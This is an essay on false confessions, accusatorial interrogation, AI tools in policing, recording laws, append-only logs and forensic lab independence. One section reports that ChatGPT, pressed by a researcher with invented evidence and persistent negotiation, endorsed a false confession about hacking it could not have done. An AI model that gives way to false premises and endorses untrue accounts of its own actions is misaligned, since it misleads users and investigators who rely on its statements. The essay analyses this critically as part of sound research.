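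People are far more likely to hit a key without noticing than to stab someone without noticing. When other researchers accused 55 students of breaking a lamp, none confessed, with or without a false witness. But uncertainty about one's own actions cannot fully explain false confessions, because in a later experiment innocent students were more likely to confess to deliberate cheating after hearing that a camera had recorded the session.

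### What 29 experiments show together

The largest synthesis of this research, *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024), pooled 29 experiments in which the researchers knew who was guilty. The experiments compared accusatorial interrogation with direct questioning, which just asks whether the person did it, and with the *information-gathering interview*, which seeks a full account and tests it against the evidence without presuming guilt.

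The study is a network meta-analysis, which combines direct and indirect comparisons. If some experiments compare methods A and B, and others compare B and C, together they also provide evidence about A and C. The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and an odds ratio above 1 means the method named first produced more confessions.

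| Comparison | Type of confession | Experiments comparing them directly | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accusatorial v information-gathering | False | 7 | 4.41 (1.77 to 10.97) | Moderate |
| Accusatorial v direct questioning | False | 20 | 3.03 (1.83 to 5.02) | Moderate |
| Information-gathering v direct questioning | False | 4 | 0.69 (0.27 to 1.78) | Not rated |
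| Accusatorial v information-gathering | True | 5 | 0.55 (0.29 to 1.05) | Low |
| Information-gathering v direct questioning | True | 5 | 2.43 (1.29 to 4.59) | Moderate |
| Accusatorial v direct questioning | True | 12 | 1.33 (0.85 to 2.10) | Not rated |

An odds ratio of 4.41 means that the odds of a false confession are 4.41 times as high, not that 4.41 times as many innocent people confess. If 10% of innocent people confess in an information-gathering interview, the odds are 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11. Multiplying by 4.41 gives 0.49, and converting back gives 0.49 ÷ 1.49, or about 33%. The ends of the interval give 16% and 55%. The 10% is an assumption, because nobody knows the real rate.

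Suppose also that police question 80 guilty and 20 innocent suspects, and that half of the guilty confess in an information-gathering interview. That gives 40 true confessions and two false ones. Under accusatorial interrogation, the pooled ratios imply about 28 true confessions and between six and seven false ones, so nearly one confession in five is false. The difference in true confessions could be due to chance, but even if accusatorial interrogation also produced 40 true confessions, about one in seven of all confessions would be false.

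The accusatorial method therefore has little to offer police who want to find the culprit. A police force that only needs someone to confess may still prefer it, because the force gains from each false confession that nobody exposes.

These estimates are a poor guide to false confession rates in real police stations. In 79% of the experiments the participants were college students, and most of the experiments took place in the United States. A student who risks a charge of cheating has less to lose than a murder suspect, which might make confessing easier, but he also doesn't face 16 hours of questioning. The direction of the effect is more credible, partly because the experiments use tactics from real interrogation manuals and participants show physical signs of stress.

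The results also varied widely between experiments. In one Japanese study, police officers did the questioning, and none of the 120 innocent men confessed under any method. Catlin and colleagues found signs that experiments with weak or null results on false confessions may be missing from the literature, so the true effect could be smaller, especially when accusatorial interrogation is compared with direct questioning. Their own certainty ratings do not follow GRADE, the standard system for rating medical evidence.

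In a more detailed analysis that separated the accusatorial tactics, false-evidence ploys and similar bluffs produced more false confessions than information-gathering interviews (odds ratio 4.47, interval 1.46 to 13.68) and fewer true ones (0.37, interval 0.16 to 0.84). Only one experiment made each comparison directly, and the false-confession model was inconsistent, so these results deserve less weight than the overall ones.

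### The Reid company's reply

The Reid company blames false confessions on officers who break its rules. Buckley (2025), in *Article Completely Misrepresents the Reid Technique*, responds to a web article about police tactics and does not discuss the experiments. He says the company teaches investigators not to threaten suspects, promise leniency, deny them their rights or question them for excessively long periods. He says it also teaches investigators to record the interrogation, withhold details of the crime so that they can test a confession, and continue investigating after they get one.

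Several of these rules would help. For example, if detectives had kept the details of the crime from Whitmore, his confession could not have contained them. Most of the experiments tested only one or two tactics in a short script, so the company could fairly say that they did not test its whole method, including its precautions.

But Buckley rules out lying about evidence only when a suspect claims to have little or no memory of the time of the crime, so his rule still allows lying to other suspects. Minimisation also remains part of the method. The Reid manual attributes any hope of leniency to the suspect's "wishful thinking", yet people who read transcripts and had nothing to gain also inferred leniency. As The Intercept recounts, Reid himself became famous for getting Darrel Parker to confess to raping and murdering his wife. Parker was innocent, and later won a settlement of $500,000.

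### Synthetic evidence in the interview room

Generative AI makes it easier to support a lie with something the suspect can see or hear. A detective could fake a laboratory report with a convincing letterhead, put the suspect's face into security footage, or clone a friend's voice to fake a recording of the friend accusing the suspect.

A 2009 experiment, done before current AI tools existed, suggests how powerful fake video evidence could be. Robert Nash and Kimberley Wade edited video of people playing a computer gambling game to make them appear to take money they were not entitled to. Everyone who faced the fake evidence confessed, and most came to believe they had done it.

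In a dissertation experiment that Catlin and colleagues included, however, a fake photograph produced no more confessions than no false evidence at all, while a written description was more effective. Kassin and Kiechel got confessions from almost everyone with only a spoken lie. More realistic evidence may therefore add less than expected, at least where a spoken lie already works. *AI-generated media and the erosion of trust in legal settings* (2025), a review of legal cases and psychological research, found no research directly examining whether generative AI can elicit false confessions.

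Police use of deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, video or audio) in interrogations is also poorly documented. *Deepfakes in Interrogations* (Logan, 2025) treats it as inevitable but still to come. *Gibson* and the Derbyshire allegations concern written material for courts and prosecutors, not interrogations. The worry about interrogations rests mainly on the long history of police lying to suspects and on how cheap the tools have become. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because a suspect who is shown a deepfake may never learn that it was fake.

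Kassin and colleagues point out that false evidence influences a suspect whether or not the officer believes it. An officer who believes an AI system's mistaken face match and confronts an innocent man with it puts him under the same pressure as an officer who invents a match.

### The law on police deception

American law has allowed police to lie about evidence since *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969), in which officers falsely told a suspect that an associate had implicated him. The Supreme Court held that the lie did not make his confession involuntary. Judges still decide whether a confession was voluntary by weighing all the circumstances, and they seldom exclude one because of deception alone.

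Twenty years later, a Florida appeals court set a limit in *State v. Cayward* (1989). Police had typed two false laboratory reports and shown them to a suspect, who then confessed. The court upheld the exclusion of his confession. It distinguished spoken lies from manufactured documents, partly because a fake report could stay in a police file and later pass for a real one in court. This concern is stronger for a synthetic video, which anyone can copy and which may carry no sign of how the police used it.

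Courts elsewhere have not consistently adopted the Florida rule. Brickey (2026) says in *Police and AI* that police can still show suspects falsified laboratory reports and photographs, and urges state legislatures to ban AI-made false evidence before its use spreads. Legislatures have so far focused on minors. Illinois and Oregon restricted deception of minors in 2021, and by early 2025 California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Indiana, Minnesota, Nevada and Utah had passed similar laws. Adults generally lack these protections, although false evidence also makes them confess.

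Logan argues that courts should reconsider *Frazier*, which rested on the assumption that an innocent person would not confess, and notes that defendants face much more pressure to plead guilty now than when it was decided in 1969. He sympathises with a general ban on police deception but singles out deepfakes because they are unusually realistic, the public overestimates its ability to detect them, and many people believe that police are not allowed to lie about evidence at all. With a clear prohibition, officers and judges would also know in advance what is allowed.

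A deepfake could plausibly be more coercive than a spoken lie because it is more realistic, but the experiments do not yet show this. If the two are equally dangerous, a ban on deepfakes alone would still allow the older and more common tactic. Such a ban might be easier to enforce than a ban on spoken lies, because a synthetic video leaves at least a file and perhaps a prompt log, unless the police delete them, while an unrecorded lie leaves no evidence.

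### Live prompts and chatbot interviewers

AI can also shape the questions officers ask. Milne and May, two interviewing researchers, wrote in The Conversation in 2026 that live prompts could help officers ask witnesses and victims open, non-leading questions. This would be an improvement, since many officers interrupt and ask closed questions even after training.

A force could also set such a tool to suggest whatever is most likely to make a suspect give in. It might recommend minimisation for a frightened teenager, or flag a nervous expression as a sign of lying and so make a poor guess look like a measurement. Even a tool that is not set up this way could reveal facts to a suspect. If it draws its questions from the case file, an officer may read out details that only the culprit should know, and the suspect may later repeat them. Investigators could trace the source only if the system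 kept its prompts along with the recording.

Chatbots could also interview people themselves, and there is some experimental evidence that this can produce false memories. In 2024 Samantha Chan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a crime and then asked them questions, five of which were misleading. A chatbot that used a language model produced more than three times as many false memories as a control condition, and 1.7 times as many as a survey. The number of false memories had not fallen a week later.

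Milne and May report similar results from their continuing research. They write, without giving figures, that chatbots which validate and elaborate on what people say can substantially reduce the accuracy of people's recall and increase their errors. They do not know how great the risk is for children, trauma survivors and people with cognitive disabilities, and they consider the question urgent.

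Both lines of research concern witnesses, and neither tests whether a chatbot can make an innocent suspect confess. But if a chatbot distorts a witness's memory, the witness can sincerely accuse the wrong person, and police may then confront that person with the accusation as genuine evidence.

### ChatGPT's confession

Paul Heaton, who studies criminal justice at the University of Pennsylvania, tried the Reid technique on ChatGPT. According to The Intercept, he accused it of hacking his email and texting his contacts, which it could not have done. The Intercept's reporter discloses a fellowship at Heaton's research centre.

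ChatGPT denied it. Heaton said things would go better if it confessed, but it kept denying the accusation. He then named a real employee of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and falsely claimed that this person had told him about a software flaw that made the hacking possible. ChatGPT now replied that the accusation seemed impossible but that it could not disprove his claims. Heaton offered to draft a confession and adjusted the wording until ChatGPT endorsed it. The final text said that OpenAI's investigation had found that a system linked to the chat sent the messages, and added, "I accept this conclusion".

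ChatGPT's false confession is weak evidence that anyone could be made to confess falsely. Kassin found the result troubling because ChatGPT does not suffer from stress, fatigue or lack of sleep. If it can confess falsely, he asked, "then who isn't vulnerable?" But developers train chatbots to be helpful and to work with what users tell them, and ChatGPT risked nothing by agreeing. It also had no memory of the alleged events to check against Heaton's story. Its final statement is closer to accepting somebody else's report than to admitting guilt. This was also a single informal trial, with no comparison to show whether the lie, the drafting or persistence alone made the difference.

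Heaton's test illustrates how an interrogator can move from a flat denial to an agreed text by introducing false evidence and then negotiating the wording. It also suggests that a chatbot may go along with a false premise if the user asserts it firmly enough, so its agreement with a detective's theory of a case is poor evidence for that theory. Evidence about how people respond to interrogation has to come from experiments on people and from real cases.

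### Direct safeguards

A ban on using false evidence in interrogations removes the tactic most clearly linked to false confessions. Kassin and colleagues say that England, Germany, Spain, Iceland, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Taiwan and all the Nordic countries already have such a ban. They want American courts to exclude any confession that police obtain by using false evidence. In the deterrence model, exclusion reduces B, the benefit of the abuse, so it can deter abuse even where nobody disciplines the officer. The court must still find out about the lie, which usually requires a complete recording of the questioning.

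Such a ban needs careful wording. An officer might get around it by bluffing, for example by saying that a camera recorded the crime and that analysts are still studying the footage. In experiments, such bluffs also increased false confessions, because innocent people expected the evidence to clear them. A ban on deliberate lies also wouldn't cover an AI error that the officer believed. Police should have to check an AI result against its source before they confront anyone with it.

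Information-gathering interviews have the best experimental support. In the main model, PEACE, which police in England and Wales introduced in 1992, officers plan the interview, explain its purpose, obtain a full account, close the interview and evaluate the result. Officers can hold back genuine evidence until the suspect has given an account. In several experiments, this led guilty people to contradict the evidence more often but made almost no difference to how often innocent people did. Holding back evidence also protects the value of a confession, because a suspect cannot repeat details that nobody has mentioned.

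Adopting the model does not guarantee that officers will follow it. England and Wales introduced compulsory recording and other protections in the 1980s, but some officers kept using pressure much like that in American interrogations. After police adopted PEACE, studies of recorded interviews found less confrontation, but a national evaluation in 2001 still found significant shortcomings. A force can train its detectives in PEACE and still reward them for confessions.

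Early access to a lawyer depends less on the police force's goodwill, because the lawyer answers to the suspect. But about four in five American suspects waive their rights, and in the mock-theft experiment innocent people did so more readily than guilty ones. A right that is easy to waive may not protect the people who most need it. Kassin and colleagues recommend that a lawyer be present whenever police interrogate young people or vulnerable adults. Some American states now require juveniles to consult a lawyer before waiving their rights, or require a lawyer to attend the interrogation. Parents are a poor substitute because they often don't know enough to protect their children there.

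There is a good case for extending the requirement to any interrogation in which police rely on AI-generated findings. Even a lawyer who is no better than the client at spotting a synthetic video can advise the client to say nothing until the police hand over the original file.

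## Records that the operator cannot change, delete or withhold

A lawyer can get an original file only if the police made one and kept it. Courts faced the same problem with confessions for most of the twentieth century, when the only record of an interrogation was whatever the officers chose to write down.

### Invented confessions

British and Australian lawyers call inventing a confession "verballing". In 1987 an English jury convicted Winston Silcott of murdering a police officer, Keith Blakelock, during a riot in London. The main evidence was a set of police interview notes that Silcott had not signed, containing remarks that sounded like an admission. Forensic scientists later examined the paper for the dents a pen leaves on the sheets beneath, and their results suggested that someone had rewritten part of the notes. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 1991. A jury later acquitted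 the two officers charged over the notes.

In Western Australia, Ray and Peter Mickelberg went to prison for stealing gold from the Perth Mint in 1982, partly because detectives said they had made admissions. The brothers denied this for two decades, but it was their word against that of the police until 2002, when one of the detectives, Tony Lewandowski, admitted that he and his superior had made the statements up. An appeal court quashed the convictions in 2004.

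### Recording the whole interrogation

The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 and its codes of practice brought tape recorders into interview rooms in England and Wales. The machines made two tapes at once. The officer sealed one, the master, in front of the suspect, and the police worked from the other. If the case went to court, the police could not break the seal without a prosecutor present, so an officer who wanted to alter the master would have had to do it in front of someone outside the force.

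Officers could still talk to a suspect in the car on the way to the station. The codes restrict such questioning and require officers to put any significant earlier remark to the suspect at the start of the recorded interview, so that any denial is at least on tape.

Two courts have made a missing recording count against the prosecution. In *McKinney v The Queen* (1991), Australia's High Court told trial judges to warn juries about the danger of convicting someone solely on a disputed confession made in police custody and not reliably corroborated. The court reasoned that police could easily make a recording, while a suspect alone with them had almost no way to prove what was said. Alaska's Supreme Court had gone further in 1985, when it ruled that courts should generally exclude a statement if police had no excuse for failing to record the interrogation at a place of detention.

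By 2025, about thirty American states and the District of Columbia required police to record at least some interrogations of people in custody. Many of the rules cover only certain serious crimes, and the consequences of not complying vary. Since 2014, federal agencies such as the FBI have followed a Justice Department policy of recording interrogations in custody by default, but a policy is easier to withdraw than a law.

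Recording seems to change how officers behave, although the evidence is thin. In an experiment that Saul Kassin and colleagues published in 2014, 61 police investigators inspected a staged crime scene and questioned a mock suspect. The researchers filmed every session but told only half of the officers about the camera. Officers who knew made less use of minimisation, and their suspects felt that they were trying less hard to get a confession. These officers were also better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones, which the researchers had not predicted. The sessions were short and the officers had nothing at stake, so the effect in a murder case could be larger or smaller.

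A later experiment by the same group compared recordings with written reports. Sixteen experienced officers each questioned two innocent mock suspects and then wrote reports. The reports often left out or understated confrontation, hints of leniency and false claims about evidence. Another 96 people then judged the cases. Compared with those who read a transcript, those who read a report thought the questioning was less pressured and were more likely to think the suspect guilty. An AI summary of an interrogation could mislead readers in the same way, which is a reason to keep the recording even when the summary looks complete.

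A recording can also mislead if it starts late. After a woman was raped and nearly killed in New York's Central Park in 1989, police questioned five teenagers for many hours without a camera. Prosecutors then filmed statements by four of them. The jurors saw the boys describe the crime in detail but did not see the questioning that had produced those details. A court threw out all five convictions in 2002, after another man confessed and his DNA matched. A film of only the final confession may be worse for an innocent suspect than no film, because it makes the statement vivid but leaves out the leading questions.

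The camera's position also affects how people judge a confession. Beginning in the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Lassiter and colleagues showed people the same confession filmed from different angles. Viewers who saw mainly the suspect thought the confession more voluntary than those who saw mainly the detective, and viewers who saw both equally fell in between. Judges and police officers had the same bias. A force that controls the camera can therefore sway viewers in its favour even when the recording is complete and genuine, which is why Lassiter recommended filming both people equally.

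### Who controls the switch

Trials of body-worn cameras offer the best evidence on what happens when the person being recorded controls the recording. In the first trial, the criminologist Barak Ariel and colleagues randomly assigned 988 police shifts in Rialto, California, over a year to have cameras or not. Officers used force about twice as often on shifts without cameras.

Ariel's team then pooled ten randomised trials from several countries and published the results in 2016. Officers on camera shifts were supposed to record every encounter with the public and to tell people they were doing so. On average, the cameras did not reduce the use of force. Using criteria they had set in advance, the researchers then grouped the trials by how closely officers had followed the recording rules. Where officers followed the rules, they used force 37% less often on camera shifts than on control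 shifts, but where they chose when to record on camera shifts, they used it 71% more often.

These figures do not prove that discretion caused the extra force. The researchers randomly assigned cameras to shifts but could not control whether officers followed the recording rules, and a force whose officers follow them probably differs in other ways, such as how closely sergeants supervise them. Each group also contained only a few trials. The same officers worked shifts with and without cameras, so habits could carry over. The counts came from the officers' own reports, and an officer who knows there is footage may report a shove he would otherwise have left out.

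However, when researchers in Washington, DC, randomly assigned body cameras among more than 2,000 officers, they found no detectable effect on force or complaints. Cynthia Lum and colleagues reviewed 30 studies in 2020 and also found no consistent effect on force, although they saw some sign that limiting officers' discretion over when to record might reduce it.

Recording may not make police gentler. But even without the 71% figure, there is a reason not to let officers choose when to record. An officer who plans to do something wrong can leave the camera off, and the remaining footage will make the force look better than it is. A recorder should start automatically, and any interruption should leave a mark that a supervisor or court can see.

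### What an AI record must contain

An operator can avoid leaving a full record of its AI use by changing a retention setting, deleting files or choosing a program that keeps fewer records. Outsiders can reconstruct how a police report or witness statement was produced only if the operator keeps the source recording, the prompts, the first draft, the edits, the model version, the user's identity and the time of each step.

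Investigators can find invented facts by checking a report against the source recording, and prompts can reveal intent, as they did in *Gibson*. The first draft shows which words the software wrote, and the record of edits shows what the officer changed and in what order. Forensic Focus' *Managing GenAI Risk In Police Investigations* recommends storing prompts, drafts and outputs with timestamps, case numbers and user IDs, so that investigators can tie each one to a person and a case.

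The model version matters because suppliers update their systems, and an expert who tests this year's model learns little about a report written with last year's. Even the same model can produce different text from the same prompt, so nobody can recover a lost draft by running the prompt again. *Generative Suspicion*, Resch's guide for defence lawyers, adds the system's settings, rejected drafts and any automatic word substitutions to the list.

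Those settings could also reveal slanting by the supplier. *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Stanley, 2026) argues that companies selling report-writing software may want reports to omit their other police products or show them in a good light. Axon Enterprise, for instance, sells report-writing software and Taser stun weapons. This is an argument about incentives, and an outsider could test it by comparing many first drafts with the recordings they were based on.

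### Axon's Draft One

Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into the narrative of a police report, which the officer edits and signs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, examined manuals, emails and other records from police agencies and found that the program did not save its drafts, so the original text was lost once the officer had pasted it into the report and closed the window.

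An Axon product manager said in a public discussion that the company did not store the draft "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. Another Axon employee compared the program to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report he types himself.

EFF replies that a typed report has one author, while a Draft One report combines text from a company's software with an officer's changes. If such a report contains a lie, the officer can blame the software, and without the draft nobody can show otherwise. EFF's argument is stronger. A million 800-word drafts would take up about five gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The main burden is the time prosecutors spend reviewing and handing over extra material. But they can quickly review a draft that closely matches the final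 report, and the defence may need to see any draft that differs sharply from it.

In 2025, some agencies could not tell which reports Axon's program, Draft One, had helped to write. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way of listing them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "Draft One". When police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled with a request for such a list, Axon exported one from its own internal data, which the police could not easily get themselves.

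Axon has since changed Draft One. Citing new legislation, it scheduled a December 2025 release for a feature that saves original drafts, and Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) explains how the feature works. Administrators can now run a report on all use of Draft One in their agency. The log records who requested a draft, which recordings it came from, the type of incident and the level of the charge. A supervisor can therefore see if an officer changed the incident type or charge level to get around a block, such as one on felony cases.

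The most serious of the remaining gaps is that the software does not store what officers tell it. Before it writes a draft, an officer can type or dictate additional details, which Axon advises officers to think of as an informal memo "for your eyes only". The software works these details into the narrative but logs only that the officer added something. An officer could use this feature to add a threat that nobody made, and the saved "AI-generated" draft would contain the threat with no sign of where it came from. Comparing the draft with the recording might show that the threat was missing from the audio, but the officer could say that the software had made it up. If the agency allows it, officers can also create a draft from their own narration instead of a recording.

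The program saves only the original draft, not the edited versions. Axon does not say in the guide whether the program keeps drafts that an officer rejects before choosing one. The log should at least show repeated requests, which could be a sign that an officer kept asking until the software produced a convenient error.

An agency administrator can also turn draft retention on or off. It is off by default, which Axon explains as a way to avoid storing drafts before an agency has updated its policies. Another setting deletes drafts along with the recordings they came from, which may happen before the agency disposes of the report itself. Axon warns agencies that must keep drafts longer not to use that setting. In Axon's own records system, partially sealing a case and redacting the narrative deletes the original draft completely unless someone downloads it first. The log records deletions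 and changes to the retention settings, so a dishonest administrator would leave a trace, but in a log that the agency's own staff consult.

Axon offers draft retention only to American agencies, but police elsewhere are also interested in AI report-writing software. In Police Professional's *AI-powered policing is endangering public trust* (2026), two Canadian academics report that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police recently completed a pilot of AI report-writing, and they call for a ban on police use of AI in Canada.

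### The laws in Utah and California

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as SB 180, took effect in May 2025 and requires every police agency to have a policy on generative AI. Any report or other police record that AI wrote, even in part, must contain a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they have read and reviewed it for accuracy. The law does not require anyone to keep drafts or prompts. The only consequence it mentions for breaching the policy is discipline by the head of the agency, so it relies on the operator to enforce the policy on itself.

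A second Utah bill would have made agencies post their AI policies publicly. The state Senate passed it 28–0 in February 2026. But the House sent it back and it died in March, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

California's SB 524, in force since January 2026 as section 13663 of the California Penal Code, requires more. A report written with AI's help must name each program used and carry a prominent notice that AI was used, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies, at a minimum, the person who used the AI and any footage used to create the report.

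The California Police Chiefs Association and a large police officers' group objected to the administrative burden. The president of the officers' group thought amendments had improved the bill, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. One of those amendments narrowed the audit trail, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *Law enforcement agencies*. Another provides that a draft does not count as the officer's statement. This sensibly addresses one police worry, that a defence lawyer could treat a software error the officer had corrected as the officer's own earlier account.

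The table compares the list of necessary records with what California requires and what Draft One stores.

| Record | California law | Draft One with draft retention on |
|---|---|---|
| Source recording | Audit trail must identify it | Logged; the agency's retention schedule decides how long the recording lasts |
| Prompts and officer's added details | Not required | Logs only that the officer added details, not their content |
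| First draft | Required for as long as the report exists | Stored |
| Later edits | Not required | Not stored |
| Model version | Program name only | Not among the log entries Axon lists |
| User | Required | Logged |
| Time | Not mentioned | Administrators can search use by date |

Felix, Kanewske and Elliott (2026), in *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape*, advise police leaders that California's rules on drafts and audit trails strengthen supervision and the integrity of evidence. That is true for honest mistakes, but an agency can comply fully with the law without keeping any prompts, which are the most useful evidence of deliberate slanting.

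The California definition may also leave out cases like *Gibson*. It covers systems that draft reports from camera footage or an officer's dictation, and a court might decide that a general chatbot given a pasted transcript is not such a system. The section sets no penalty for an agency that loses its drafts.

Two cases in Arizona in November 2026 show that a disclaimer alone reveals little. In one, a state trooper's report on a suspected drunk driver ended with a line saying that an AI program called Truleo had assisted. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), Daniel Fenzel, who presided over the hearing, could not tell whether AI had written the allegations. He therefore could not determine probable cause and released the man, although the case may return to court.

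Fenzel later considered a domestic violence arrest in which the officer had used Draft One. He found probable cause for two lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight, because he knew little about how much the AI had contributed. He rejected the most serious charge mainly because the report described no specific threat.

Between the hearings for the two arrests, the county prosecutor's office sent police a template for disclosing AI use in future reports. According to the Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026), the template states that the officer used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid". Some officers can sign that truthfully, but a dishonest officer can paste the same sentence under a report that the software largely invented, and a reviewer would need the drafts and prompts to tell the difference.

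### Append-only logs

The operator must not be able to rewrite these records unnoticed. An *append-only log* makes later changes visible. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short value called a hash. With a good hash function, changing one letter of the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same hash.

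The log links each entry to everything before it. If e(i) is entry number i, H is the hash function and h(i) is the hash stored with that entry, then

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i)).

In a simplified version, each entry has a code number and h(0) = 1. H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new code and takes the remainder after division by 97. In the original log, the first hash is 19 and the second entry's code is 45. Since 7 × 19 + 45 = 178, the second hash is 81.

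| i | Original entry | Code | h(i) | Entry after tampering | Code | h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officer uploads interview | 12 | 19 | Officer uploads interview | 12 | 19 |
| 2 | Officer asks for the most damaging version | 45 | 81 | Officer asks for a neutral summary | 20 | 56 |
| 3 | System stores first draft | 30 | 15 | System stores first draft | 30 | 34 |

Changing only the second entry has changed the third hash from 15 to 34. In this toy version, a forger could hide the change by also altering the third entry so that its code becomes 11, which returns the final hash to 15. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody can feasibly find such an alteration.

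Even so, an operator that controls the whole log can change the second entry, recalculate every later hash and present a consistent log. Someone outside can detect this if they already hold the latest hash. If a court received the value 15 on the day of the interview and the police later produce a log ending in 34, the court can tell that something has changed. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described linked timestamps like these in 1991, and their company later printed a hash each week in the *New York Times*, where no customer could alter it.

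Secrecy is a weak objection to sending out a hash of the log, because the hash does not disclose informants' names or any other text in the log. A hash is also tiny, so the agency can send one every few minutes. Frequent hashes are safer because the operator can still rewrite anything logged since the last one. If the agency sends only one a day, at midnight, an officer who enters an incriminating prompt at nine in the morning has fifteen hours to delete it.

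The hash can reveal that entries were deleted, but it cannot restore them. If the police lose the entire log and blame a faulty disk, the court will have a hash but no log to check it against. It would be stronger to also give the court a copy of the entries, encrypted with a key that the police do not control. In the deterrence model, this copy raises k, the probability that the record survives, which the hash alone does not. Without such a copy, the judge needs a rule like Alaska's for unrecorded interrogations, under which an unexplained gap counts against the prosecution.

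The log also cannot show whether an entry was true when someone made it. An officer may use a colleague's account, or give the software a transcript he has already doctored, and the log will then preserve a false name or a false transcript. If he never uses the logged system, there will be no entry.

### Signed images and recordings

Signed provenance data does a similar job for photographs, audio and video. A camera calculates a hash of the image and signs it with a secret digital key, often together with the time and the device's identity. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the image has changed since. Under C2PA, the main industry standard, editing programs can add their own signed entries, so a viewer can see which program altered the file.

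If police in Westbrook, Maine, had kept a signed original of their drug photograph, comparing it with the published version would have exposed the app's changes immediately. But a signature cannot show that the scene photographed was genuine. An officer can plant drugs and photograph them, or point a signing camera at a screen showing a deepfake. Many programs also strip provenance data when someone copies or uploads a file, so missing provenance data is weak evidence of forgery.

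The signing device can fail too. In 2025 a photographer found that a Nikon camera could be made to sign an image it had not taken, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued for the feature. Police who held the signing keys for their own cameras could sign any image without needing such a flaw. The keys should therefore stay inside the device or with someone outside the force.

### Officers who use private chatbots

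All of these measures fail if an officer opens a chatbot on his own phone, pastes in an interview and copies the answer into a statement. The force has no log, and the final text may show no sign of AI use. The chatbot's supplier may have the conversation if he used an account, but according to Forensic Focus, many tools work without logging in, and the record of the session is then lost. An officer who knows that the approved system stores his prompts has a good reason to use a private one for anything improper, so better official logs could move the worst conduct to tools that the force does not log.

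Few authorities have addressed unapproved AI use by police. Handlogten (2026), in *Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?*, describes a November 2026 search for American guidance on the subject, which found none from a state attorney general or from the state offices that oversee criminal justice data. The FBI's security policy for such data, revised in June 2026, mentions artificial intelligence once, in a passage on detecting malicious software. New York, New Jersey and Washington have guidelines on keeping sensitive data out of public AI tools, but these cover state employees in general.

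Handlogten found internal rules at two state police agencies. The Washington State Patrol bars unauthorised AI applications on its devices. As described, that rule would not cover an officer's personal phone. The Illinois State Police forbids its staff to enter criminal justice or personal information into any public AI system, which covers personal phones too, although the agency would still have to detect violations. Most local agencies have only whatever rules they write for themselves.

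A ban on its own is therefore weak. An easy-to-use approved tool would at least remove the innocent reasons for using other tools, and blocking chatbots on police computers would make any remaining unapproved use more deliberate. A force could also require officers to sign a declaration, on every report and statement, that they used no AI beyond what the log shows. This increases S in the deterrence model, because an officer who hides a chatbot session makes a false declaration as well as breaching policy, but it barely changes the chance of detection.

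The best check may be to compare the statement with the recording of the interview, which exposes an invented fact whichever program produced it. That works only if the force recorded the witness, and the recording rules that followed the verballing scandals were mostly written for suspects. Nobody knows how many officers use private chatbots. Handlogten is surveying command staff at American agencies about this, with the first round closing in February 2027, but they may not know the answer.

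## Forensic laboratories independent of police and prosecutors

An expert may need to examine a bloodstain, a bullet, a hard drive or even a recording that nobody has altered. In many places the police employ that expert, who is also the person best placed to contradict them if they want a particular answer.

### How the police can influence a laboratory

A police chief who runs a laboratory controls its budget, staffing and promotions, such as Joyce Gilchrist's early promotion in Oklahoma City. A laboratory's funding can also depend directly on convictions. The researchers Roger Koppl and Meghan Sacks pointed out in 2013 that several American states funded laboratories partly through fees that defendants paid only if they were convicted. In North Carolina the fee was $600.

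Investigators usually choose which samples to send, and a laboratory cannot test a cigarette end that stays in the police store. They may also control who sees the results. When prosecutors in New Orleans hid a blood test result in John Thompson's case, a more independent laboratory would have made no difference unless it had also sent its report to the defence.

Pressure for quick results affects honest and dishonest analysts alike, but the least visible influence is information about the case. A detective who mentions that the suspect has confessed lets the analyst know which result is expected without asking for it.

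Kukucka's *Combating Confirmation Bias* describes the case of Barry Laughman, who confessed to raping and murdering an elderly neighbour. The rapist had type A blood and Laughman had type B. The chemist devised theories that reconciled the blood with the confession instead of reporting a mismatch, and Laughman spent 16 years in prison.

### Experiments on bias

DNA analysis is reputed to be immune to bias. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, tested whether it is, using evidence from a gang rape case in Georgia. One of the attackers had made a plea deal and named other men, who denied involvement. State law required corroboration before a court could use his testimony, so the prosecution needed the DNA evidence. The original analysts, who worked within that investigation, concluded that one of the men could not be excluded as a contributor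 to the mixture of DNA from the victim.

The researchers gave the same data to 17 analysts at another accredited government laboratory in North America. These analysts received the technical details, such as the DNA concentration, but nothing about the plea deal.

| Conclusion about the suspect | Analysts without case information |
|---|---|
| Excluded | 12 |
| Inconclusive | 4 |
| Cannot be excluded | 1 |

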